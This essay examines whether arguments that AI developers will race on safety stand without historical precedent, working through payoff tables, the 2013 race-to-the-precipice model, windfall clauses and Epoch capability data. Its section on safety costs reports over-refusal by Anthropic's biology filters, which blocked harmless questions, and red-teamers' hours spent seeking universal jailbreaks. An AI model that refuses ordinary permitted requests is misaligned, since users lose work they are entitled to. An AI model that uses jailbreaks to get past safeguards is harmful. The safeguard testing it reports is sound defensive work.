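# Do race and incentive arguments about AI developers stand without historical precedent?

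## What race arguments claim and what they need in order to stand without history

A race argument is an argument that competition will make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) take more risk than they would all prefer. These developers are the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in some versions the states that host them. Formal versions go back at least to 2013, when a model of a race to build the first AI began to circulate. The argument became a practical matter for the industry in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support. The obstacle, they write, is each firm's fear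 that its competitors would keep going while it held back. At the end of the month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast anyone develops.

People who make race arguments often support them with history, most often the nuclear arms race, and sometimes patent contests or industries in which competition weakened safety. It is hard to tell whether the arguments would hold without those cases, because an argument can draw a premise, a number in a model, or even a single word from a past case.

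### Five premises and a conclusion

Most versions of the argument come down to the following.

1. Being first is worth far more than being second.
2. Safety costs speed.
3. Part of the harm from an accident falls on people other than the developer that caused it.
4. The people who make the decisions respond to these payoffs.
5. No enforceable agreement binds the developers.

Therefore every developer takes more risk than the developers would jointly choose.

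Premise 1 can hold to different degrees. At the extreme, the contest is winner-take-all, and the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm's profit rises continuously with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises.

Premise 2 covers two ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that safety work uses staff and computing power, so a lab that does more of it builds more slowly. The second is that going slowly is itself the safety measure, because safety research needs calendar time. In Gan's model, which rests on the second idea, each lab's safety effort is fixed and the labs choose only how hard to push capability research.

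Economists call the harm in premise 3 an externality because it falls on people other than the one who decides. Those people include the general public as well as rival developers, but the models tend to include only the harm to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took any of the wider social losses into account. "More risk than they would jointly choose" is therefore a modest standard, because it compares what developers do with what would suit developers, and the public might want still less risk.

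### The argument in numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each can be careful or hurry. If both do the same, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 90 percent of the time. Each developer that hurries also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. A developer that hurries alone expects 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and its careful rival expects 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If both hurry, the chance of an accident is 40 percent and each expects 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. In each cell below, A's expected payoff comes first.

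| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0.8, 7.2 |
| **A hurries** | 7.2, 0.8 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, since A can go from 5 to 7.2 by hurrying. Nor is it an equilibrium when only one developer hurries, since the careful one can go from 0.8 to 3 by hurrying too. The only equilibrium is for both to hurry, which gives each 3, though both would prefer the 5 they would get from mutual care. Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who serve longer sentences if both confess than if both keep quiet.

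The arithmetic uses all five premises. The 90 percent figure combines the first two. When A starts to hurry against a careful B, A gains 2.2 and B loses 4.2, and B's loss is the externality. Each developer picks the option with the higher payoff for itself. No contract penalizes hurrying, though a fine of more than 2.2 would make care the better choice for both.

The conclusion follows from numbers like these, but not from rivalry alone. Suppose a developer that hurries while its rival is careful wins only 60 percent of the time, and nothing else changes. Against a careful rival, hurrying now yields 4.8 and being careful yields 5. Against a hurrying rival, hurrying yields 3 and being careful yields 3.2. Care is now the better choice in both cases, so there is no race, although the developers are still rivals and an accident would still hurt both. Other payoffs would give a game with two equilibria,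 in which each developer does what it expects the other to do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models an AI race in which each round is a Deadlock game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both play safe get 1 each in a round, and two who both play unsafe get 2 each, so within a single round both do better if both are unsafe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because risk accumulates. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each in total, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster. Always playing unsafe is therefore the worse joint outcome only if the chance of disaster is above 9/68, or about 13 percent. Applying this structure to real developers requires a claim about how large the risk is.

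### Four kinds of support

A premise in such an argument can have four kinds of support, and they are worth very different amounts.

An author may stipulate the premise, as with the 90 percent above, which nobody derived or measured. This is respectable if the author says the premise is stipulated. Gan, for instance, labels the model's inputs in a table as assumed, imposed, fitted, or taken from another group's scenario.

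An author may support a premise with observations of AI developers themselves, and Premise 5 has some support of this kind. The September accord is public and contains no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking its terms. This is evidence about these companies this year, and it does not depend on a comparison with the Cold War.

Premise 4 usually rests on a general regularity about agents, such as that people respond to incentives. A sceptic may object, with some justice, that such a regularity only summarises many past cases, so the argument still depends on history. But the regularity would survive the loss of any one case, whereas an argument that leans on the nuclear arms race may lose much of its support without it. The main weakness of general regularities is that they are vague. The fact that executives respond to incentives does not settle whether they respond more to market share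 or to the fear of being blamed for a disaster.

Finally, an author may rely on a particular precedent, for example by supporting premise 1 with the claim that "the company that wins will hold the market the way a patent holder does." Arguing from precedent is also legitimate if the author shows that the old and new cases are alike in the respects that matter. It becomes a problem when the author does not notice that they are making the comparison.

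The argument "The United States and China are in an AI arms race, so neither will slow down" leaves out the payoffs, the size of the risk and the value of being first. A reader who accepts it is probably filling the gap with what they know of the Cold War, when two hostile governments each had good reason to think that falling behind would be fatal, and neither could see clearly what the other was building. Some of that may be true of AI, but the argument gives no reason to think so. Even the Cold War doesn't reliably show that rivals won't slow down, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

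One way to test a race argument is to replace "arms race" with the five premises, stated as claims about AI, and see whether "neither will slow down" still follows. It may well not follow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the international politics literature in which scholars developed the security dilemma and the game of Chicken. According to its subtitle, self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

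### What a model inherits from its ancestors

Many of the formal models derive from an economic theory about patents, which raises a similar worry that their conclusions may be about patents rather than AI. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, names patent-race theory as one source.

Patent-race theory studies firms that compete to make an invention when only the first to succeed gets paid. Its founding papers include Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. In the version that Vickers (1985) sets out in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, the winner receives profits worth V and the losers receive nothing. Each firm *i* decides at the start how much research effort *xᵢ* to buy, at a cost *c(xᵢ)*. Effort buys a hazard rate, which here means the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the invention,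 given that it has not made it yet. With a discount rate *r*, and with *X* for the total effort of all firms, firm *i* expects

*xᵢV / (r + X) − c(xᵢ)*.

Each firm chooses its effort to maximize this payoff, given what the others do. But *X* is in the denominator of every firm's payoff, so when firm *i* does a little more, it lowers the payoff of each rival *j* at the rate *xⱼV / (r + X)²*. Firm *i*'s own payoff does not include that loss. So with a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, which is one of Loury's results. Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise find that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially optimal level.

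These results follow from the assumptions, and would follow even if nobody had ever filed a patent. An author who borrows the equations therefore gets a way of deriving conclusions but no evidence about how firms that seek patents behave. Even good data on whether drug companies overspend on patent races would not determine whether the equations are true of AI labs.

The older patent-race models also differ from AI race models on risk, the point that matters most here. Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude that a market may combine excessively fast research with *insufficient* risk-taking. They mean the risk in the research itself, not the risk of an accident that would harm every firm. Fudenberg and Koh say that the older models lack the common disaster hazard in their own model. A reader who thought that AI race models simply repeat what economists learned from patents would therefore get the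 direction of the risk result wrong.

The older theory is also too unsettled to lend much authority. In Loury's version, firms pay for research in one lump at the start, and each firm does less research as the number of rivals grows. In a variant by Lee and Wilde, firms pay as they go, and each firm's rate of effort rises with the number of rivals. Vickers calls it a "rather unsatisfactory position" to have two models with dissimilar results and little reason to prefer either. He adds that, properly speaking, they are not models of races, because they leave out the effect of past effort.

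A race argument would rely on precedent if it took a number from the patent record, such as an estimate of how strongly research spending has improved a drug company's chance of being first. Gan instead calibrates the corresponding number, which means choosing it so that the model reproduces an assumed racing speed. Critics could object that this is stipulation, but nothing in the calibration is borrowed from patents.

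### Models as analogies

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) raises a deeper challenge to the idea that a model can do without precedent. It argues that economists keep using models whose assumptions they know to be false because they often treat a model as a "theoretical case", something like an observation made by pure logic, rather than as a general rule. Its example is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and trade can collapse. On this reading, Akerlof in effect reports one case, in which idealised buyers and sellers with certain information behaved in a certain way. An economist who faces a real market then asks how similar it is to that case, and weighs the case alongside experiments, statistics and historical examples. Akerlof's model gets no privileged status in this weighing, and no formula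 settles the degree of similarity, so readers have to judge it for themselves and may disagree.

If this is right, a race argument without history still rests on a comparison. Its author compares OpenAI and Google to two idealised developers in a table instead of to a real precedent, and asks the reader to accept that they are alike.

The reply is that anyone can apply a model by checking its premises one at a time, without judging overall resemblance. The table above supports a conditional statement: *if* the prize, the odds and the risks are as shown, *then* both developers hurry. If someone establishes the "if" for actual AI companies, the "then" follows by logic, however little the companies resemble A and B in other respects. Gilboa and colleagues call this procedure the classical view of science, in which one starts from empirically valid assumptions and derives conclusions from them.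 Their thesis is about what economists mostly do, based on their own long acquaintance with the field, and they say they make no claim about whether it is the best method. So the thesis and the reply can both be true.

No premise in a simple model is exactly true, but a calculation can show how wrong a premise may be before the conclusion fails. In the table, hurrying is the better choice whenever a developer that hurries alone wins more than 62.5 percent of the time, and this threshold is the same whether the rival is careful or not. The premise that needs checking is therefore much weaker than the 90 percent in the example. An investigator who was unsure whether the true figure is 75 or 95 percent could still draw the conclusion with confidence, so long as the other numbers held.

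Some judgement of similarity remains, because somebody has to decide what counts as "hurrying" in a real company and whether to treat a company as a single decision-maker. But those questions are about AI companies, and they can be answered without reference to missiles or patents. I think the limit of the reply is that it works only for premises somebody can check. Release dates and contracts can be checked, but the probability that a future system causes a catastrophe can't be, at least for now. An argument that depends on the exact size of that probability will still have to assume a number, however carefully one examines the other premises.

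The same four economists later described a use of theory that fits race arguments better than prediction does. *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that one situation usually admits several reasonable models. If a conclusion holds in all of them, the theory predicts it. If it holds only in some, economists can still use the theory to criticise anyone who took the conclusion for granted, by exposing the hidden assumption it depends on. Changing 90 percent to 60 in the table was a small exercise of this kind. It shows that "they compete, so they will race" leaves out a premise about how much speed is worth, though it predicts nothing about AI companies.

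### Questions for each case

Formal models, policy arguments, a wargame, laboratory experiments and company records all bear on whether AI developers will race. They are hard to compare directly, but the same questions can be asked about each.

- What does the author stipulate? This includes numbers that the author tuned to reach a target.
- What does the author derive, and over what range of the stipulated numbers does it hold?
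- What has anyone observed in AI developers themselves, as opposed to students in a laboratory or officials in a game?
- What does the author borrow from particular past cases, whether by an explicit comparison, an estimate or a loaded word?
- What changes if the borrowed part goes?

An argument that AI developers will race may still reach a true conclusion if its historical precedent fails. As Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) observe in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, when a set of assumptions implies a conclusion, the failure of one assumption does not show that the conclusion is false. But the argument's author would then need to give another reason to believe the premise that the precedent supported.

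## The 2013 model of a race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the race argument into a model simple enough to solve by hand. It is an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The paper calls the contest an "arms race" but contains no data and discusses no past race, so it is a good test of what a race argument can show from assumptions alone.

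### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is drawn independently at random from 0 to a ceiling *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds its AI first and wins.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all.

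The ceiling *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 10, the gap in skill between two teams is usually larger than one point, so corner-cutting rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.1, any team can make up any gap in skill by giving up a tenth of full safety.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

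In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they should all choose the same safety level *s* in equilibrium, and each then wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at *s*.

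1. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats rivals that would have finished ahead of it by less than ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*.
2. If it wins it expects *s*, and if a rival wins it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth *es*, and the extra chance of winning is worth ε*es*/*μ*.
3. With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it ε/*n*.

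A team gains by cutting safety as long as *es*/*μ* is larger than 1/*n*. The cutting stops when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Since safety cannot exceed 1, a result above 1 means every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, a disaster happens half the time, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues derive this conclusion of the race argument without appealing to precedent.

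### When teams know more

Suppose now that each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from cutting corners and more to lose. The same balancing of gain against loss gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with full enmity that is *x*/2. The winner is the most capable team, and it takes a large risk only if it is weak itself, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. Averaging over the possible winners gives a disaster risk of

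1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking can be better for the runner-up only if *es* is larger than Δ. The leader therefore chooses safety Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. A small gap therefore leads to less safety. The average risk is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*, and the formula gains a further term, (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), when *μ* is larger.

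For two teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 |

In all three versions, the most capable team wins. It would also have won if no team had cut corners on safety, so the race adds danger without changing the winner.

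### What Armstrong and colleagues derive and what they stipulate

Some results are what one would expect. Risk falls as *μ* rises, because cutting corners then gives a team less advantage. It also falls as enmity falls. Adding teams raises the risk both when no team knows any team's capability and when every team knows them all. With *μ* = 1, full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.80.

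Under private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With enmity at one half and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At *μ* = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk in their model is never higher when teams lack information than when they have it. They call this an information hazard, a term for harm that comes from spreading true information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and *μ*. With full enmity and *μ* no larger than 1, the risks are identical. At *μ* = 4, two teams with full enmity run a risk of 0.08 if capabilities are private and 0.23 if they are public. With low enmity and low *μ*, public information is safer, as the right-hand column of the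 table shows.

All of this depends on the following stipulated premises.

- One team wins, and only its AI can cause a disaster.
- Safety and speed trade off one for one, at every level of safety and for every team.
- A team that takes full precautions makes disaster impossible.
- A disaster is equally bad for every team, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other.
- The team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.
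- Each team chooses its safety level once.

The third assumption may be the most generous to the developers, because it means that they already know how to build a safe AI and only have to decide whether to make the sacrifices that requires. If nobody knows how, some risk will remain whatever the teams agree to do.

The one-for-one exchange between safety and speed matters less than it seems, because changing it is equivalent to changing *μ*. If safety slowed teams half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*, and the risk would fall in every version of the model. How much safety slows real teams is a separate question about how labs work.

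Each team in the model chooses its precautions only once, so the model leaves out time. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet by which teams might reach the equilibrium, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others, but the equations do not include this process. A team cannot watch its rival, punish it for cutting corners, or become more careful as the danger becomes clearer. Two-firm models from 2026 let firms respond to each other over time, and in some of them restraint can last.

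"Racing to the Precipice" calls its model simple, and a footnote lists possible refinements, such as uneven enmity between teams and imprecise information about capability. The abstract of the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds that the model shows how to make AI development safer if its results hold in more realistic models, a condition the 2013 abstract lacked.

### A model that fits other races

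Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for AI but say that it applies to similar races, especially technological ones in which reaching the goal first is a large advantage. They are right, since nothing in the equations refers to AI. The derivations would be the same if *c* meant skill at designing pathogens or building a reactor.

Like the patent-race equations, the model is so general that it neither depends on precedent nor provides evidence that AI is a race of this kind. Establishing that AI is such a race requires separate evidence that the model's assumptions are roughly true of AI developers, as well as values for *n*, *μ* and *e*.

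Armstrong and colleagues do not attempt this. The number of teams can be counted, at least roughly, but to estimate *μ*, one would need to know how far a lab could get ahead by dropping all its precautions, compared with how much labs differ in skill. Nobody has measured that. A risk of 0.67 is therefore the model's result for two teams with *μ* = 1, not an estimate of the chance that OpenAI or Google will cause a catastrophe. The finding that less enmity means less risk is more useful, because it holds for every value of *n* and *μ* at which there is any risk to reduce. The comparison of private with public information reverses as these values change, so it is of little use until somebody knows them.

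If we took the model's missing values from a famous race, for example by setting enmity at 1 because the Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, the argument would then depend on historical precedent.

### Sharing the prize

Companies could change the enmity between them by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an earlier proposal to the 2013 model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Under the proposal, AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes.

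Say the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, and the firms regard the donation as some fraction *d* as bad as a disaster (*d* = 0 if they value it as much as their own profits). Then the firms behave exactly as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

Two firms with full enmity, *μ* = 1 and public information face a risk of 0.67. If they pledge half the prize to causes they value fully, effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk to 0.42, as in the table above. If they pledge all of it, effective enmity falls to zero, so neither firm gains anything by winning and both choose full safety.

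Firms in the model often want to sign, though this is less obvious. For two firms with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that pledging the whole prize leaves both better off if they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. In the more dangerous case above, with full enmity and *μ* = 1, the limit under their formula is 83 percent. Without a clause, each firm expects a payoff of only 0.17, so it has little to give up. The firms that race hardest therefore have the most to gain from signing. A firm that already knows it is far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing from the clause, and would be worse off if it disliked the donations at all.

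In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They also admit that a firm with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. The clause assumes an enforceable agreement among the developers, which is a lot to assume and contradicts the earlier premise that none exists. Still, much of the danger in the 2013 model comes from how the prize is divided. Changing only that division, with the same tradeoff between safety and speed, can reduce the risk from 0.67 to zero. Their variant still has one winner, and they leave the case of several winners to future research.

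### Letting the weaker side win

A team that is ahead by a hair in the 2013 model wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change this rule so that a higher score only improves the odds. In their model two states compete, and a state with score *k*₁ beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

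They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10, and more than 99 percent when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

When decisiveness, *m*, is close to zero, corner-cutting hardly changes the odds of winning, and both states choose full safety whether capabilities are private or public. The risk rises steadily with *m* when each state knows only its own capability, or neither state's. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher at the top of *m*'s range than at the bottom.

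Part of the 2013 finding about information still holds after the change. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, never run more risk than states that know their own. But knowing a rival's capability increases the risk only in some races. With *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. This difference does not last at the extreme of decisiveness, where the 2013 formulas put both risks at about 0.49. A government deciding whether labs should disclose their capabilities to each other could not get an answer from either paper without first estimating how decisive the race is.

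Other changes to the 2013 model make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser also runs risky tests and can therefore cause a disaster too. In a race between two states with *μ* = 1, full enmity and no information, where the higher score always wins, their formula gives *s* = 0.25 instead of 0.5 if the safety of the winner and the loser count equally. The risk rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Each state now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This seems closer to AI, where several companies deploy powerful systems at once, than the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster.

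However, being behind does not necessarily make a state reckless. In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap and secret or open capabilities. The American and Soviet missile race of the 1950s is their example of a large gap kept secret, the space race of a small gap in the open, South Africa's hidden nuclear programme of a small gap kept secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of a large gap in the open. Some of these cases fit the model loosely. The missile race was a build-up in numbers, with the United States going from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves separate such build-ups from the races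 for new technology that they model. The United States also raced because it wrongly believed it was behind, when the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles in 1961. States in the model could not make this mistake, because they all know the true spread of capabilities.

Dropping the four cases would leave the proofs unchanged but weaken the suggestion that real governments behave as the proofs describe. The cases are already weak evidence for that, since there is only one for each combination and the authors chose it. One extension relies more on history. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a disaster be worse for some states than for others, and suggest that it is worse for democracies, partly because democracies have tended to take more care to reduce casualties in war. That reason depends on whether the wartime record is a good precedent for AI accidents.

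### Whether AI has a single winner

The winner-take-all premise can be partly checked against AI itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had stayed at the top of the index for about a year. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

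Followers are not far behind either. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models have trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to a separate Epoch AI comparison.

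These figures count against a crude version of the premise, in which whoever has the best model takes the market. But the count looks more dramatic than it is. The seven weeks are how long a model leads, and a company can lead for longer. OpenAI kept its lead in April 2026 when its GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's scores. The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7, and the range of plausible values around each is more than ten points wide.

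Even a perfect count of lead changes could not show whether a final, decisive lead exists. The 2013 model does not include leads before the finish, so it makes no prediction about how often they change. It is consistent with a race in which the front-runner changes every seven weeks until one team builds a system that gives it a decisive lead. A long period of ordinary competition in which no such system appears would not contradict the model either, but the model would then be the wrong one to use.

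The estimates of lag have a similar limit, because they measure how quickly followers match a given score, while the premise concerns what a leader can do before then. GPT-4's year-long lead did not end the competition, which is decent evidence that a year was not decisive at that level of capability. A four-month lead might be decisive for a company whose AI could do most of its research or disable its rivals' systems. The scores from 2023 to 2026 don't show whether such a system will exist, or whether rivals would have one soon after.

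Short leads can also lower the safety the model predicts. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the gap to the runner-up divided by the enmity. Labs can see each other's scores on public tests, so their situation is closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows anything. Leads that change every few weeks suggest that Δ is small, which lowers safety. They may also suggest that labs lose little by coming second, which means a low *e* and raises safety. The net effect depends on the ratio, but the index measures neither quantity in the units the model needs. Δ has to be measured by how much safety a lab would have to give up to close the gap, and *e* by how bad a lab considers losing compared with a disaster.

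## Whether safety work slows developers down

In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gives up one point of its score for every point of safety. The underlying claim that safety work slows developers down is about technology, and anyone with the right figures could check it.

Safety work slows developers down by widely different amounts, depending on the kind. It includes testing models before release, giving computing power to safety research, limiting what products will do, and using training methods that make a model both safer and more useful. Pausing training or withholding a model is a separate case because the delay is itself the safety measure, so it slows the developer by definition.

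### Testing and safety research

Anthropic screens conversations with Claude using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to spot dangerous requests and answers. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, people spent 1,700 hours trying to get past the latest version without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method for getting a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. This testing took about as many hours as one person works in a year, which a large company can easily afford.

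However, testing may take longer as safeguards improve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four universal jailbreaks in an older system after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one in a stronger system, after 100 hours. Five cases with self-reported hours are weak evidence, but rarer flaws should take longer to find.

In a race, calendar time matters more than working hours, and testing adds calendar time only if the release waits for it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for a much better filter would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". This is the company's own estimate, for one subject and one model. Still, the median model to top Epoch AI's index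 stays there for about seven weeks, so a developer could lose the lead through a delay of that length.

Anthropic avoided the delay by accepting a cruder filter, and it made a similar choice elsewhere in the same launch. It hid from users its limits on help with building advanced AI. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that visible limits have to be robust because users can probe them, and that this "takes time to get right". Anthropic later called hiding the limits the wrong tradeoff and made them visible.

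Reports that a company has shortened its testing are hard to interpret. A company that tests for two weeks instead of two months may be testing less thoroughly under pressure, or it may have better tools. Either way, we don't learn how much the longer test would have slowed development.

The delay from safety research is easier to estimate, because chips running safety experiments can't run capability experiments at the same time. In one 2026 model of the race, 5 percent of computing power goes to safety. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's progress would then take a year and 19 days. With a 30 percent share, it would take about a year and five months. The real delays are probably shorter, since the last chips added to a project usually help less than the first, and some safety findings help developers build better models.

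### Limits on what a product will do

A filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 19 extra refusals. A summary on Anthropic's website, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant.

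Later versions first needed more computing and then much less. A classifier that read both sides of a conversation was harder to fool but used about 50 percent more computing than the first system. Anthropic's engineers then added a lightweight first check, which reads numbers the model already computes while writing an answer and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent for traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rate on harmless queries was 0.05 percent.

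So the cost of one kind of safety measure fell more than 20-fold in about a year, while the protection improved. I think these figures understate what full safety would cost, because developers tend to deploy and publicise the measures that turn out to be affordable. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first system's cost and refusal rate made it less practical to deploy. A measure that doubled the cost of running a model might never reach the public.

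The larger drawback of Fable 5's filters was the questions they blocked. At launch, Anthropic said the filters would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and pass the flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the filters lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93 percent to 56 percent. The loss was small on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0 percent overall. In August, Anthropic reported that a more precise filter diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests.

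A biologist lost most of what was new in the model, while a programmer may have noticed nothing, so an average such as "5 percent of sessions" is a poor guide to how much a particular user lost.

It is less clear that limits on a public model slow its developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A filter on the public version does not make the model less capable or stop the company's own researchers from using it without the filter. The filter can reduce revenue and send customers to a rival, which matters in a contest for market share. In the 2013 model, though, the score decides who builds the first AI, and a public filter would barely affect that score.

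### Safety work that improves the product

Learning from human feedback is the standard historical example of safety work that also benefited developers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers with an interest in safety helped to develop the method in the 2010s as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. The method also turned text predictors into assistants that people wanted to use, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, depended on it.

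In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) note that models perform better when they write out their reasoning before answering, and that the written reasoning also makes them easier to oversee. But they expect other safe designs to have drawbacks. An agent that has to explain itself in terms people can follow may be slower. Monitoring uses computing power, adds delay and complexity, and reduces privacy. They give no figures for any of these drawbacks.

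They also suggest that safety work may put developers at a greater disadvantage as agents improve. Today's agents are unreliable, so users want them to check in often, which is also good for safety. Once agents are reliable, users may prefer to leave them alone, and a developer that still requires check-ins will have a less attractive product.

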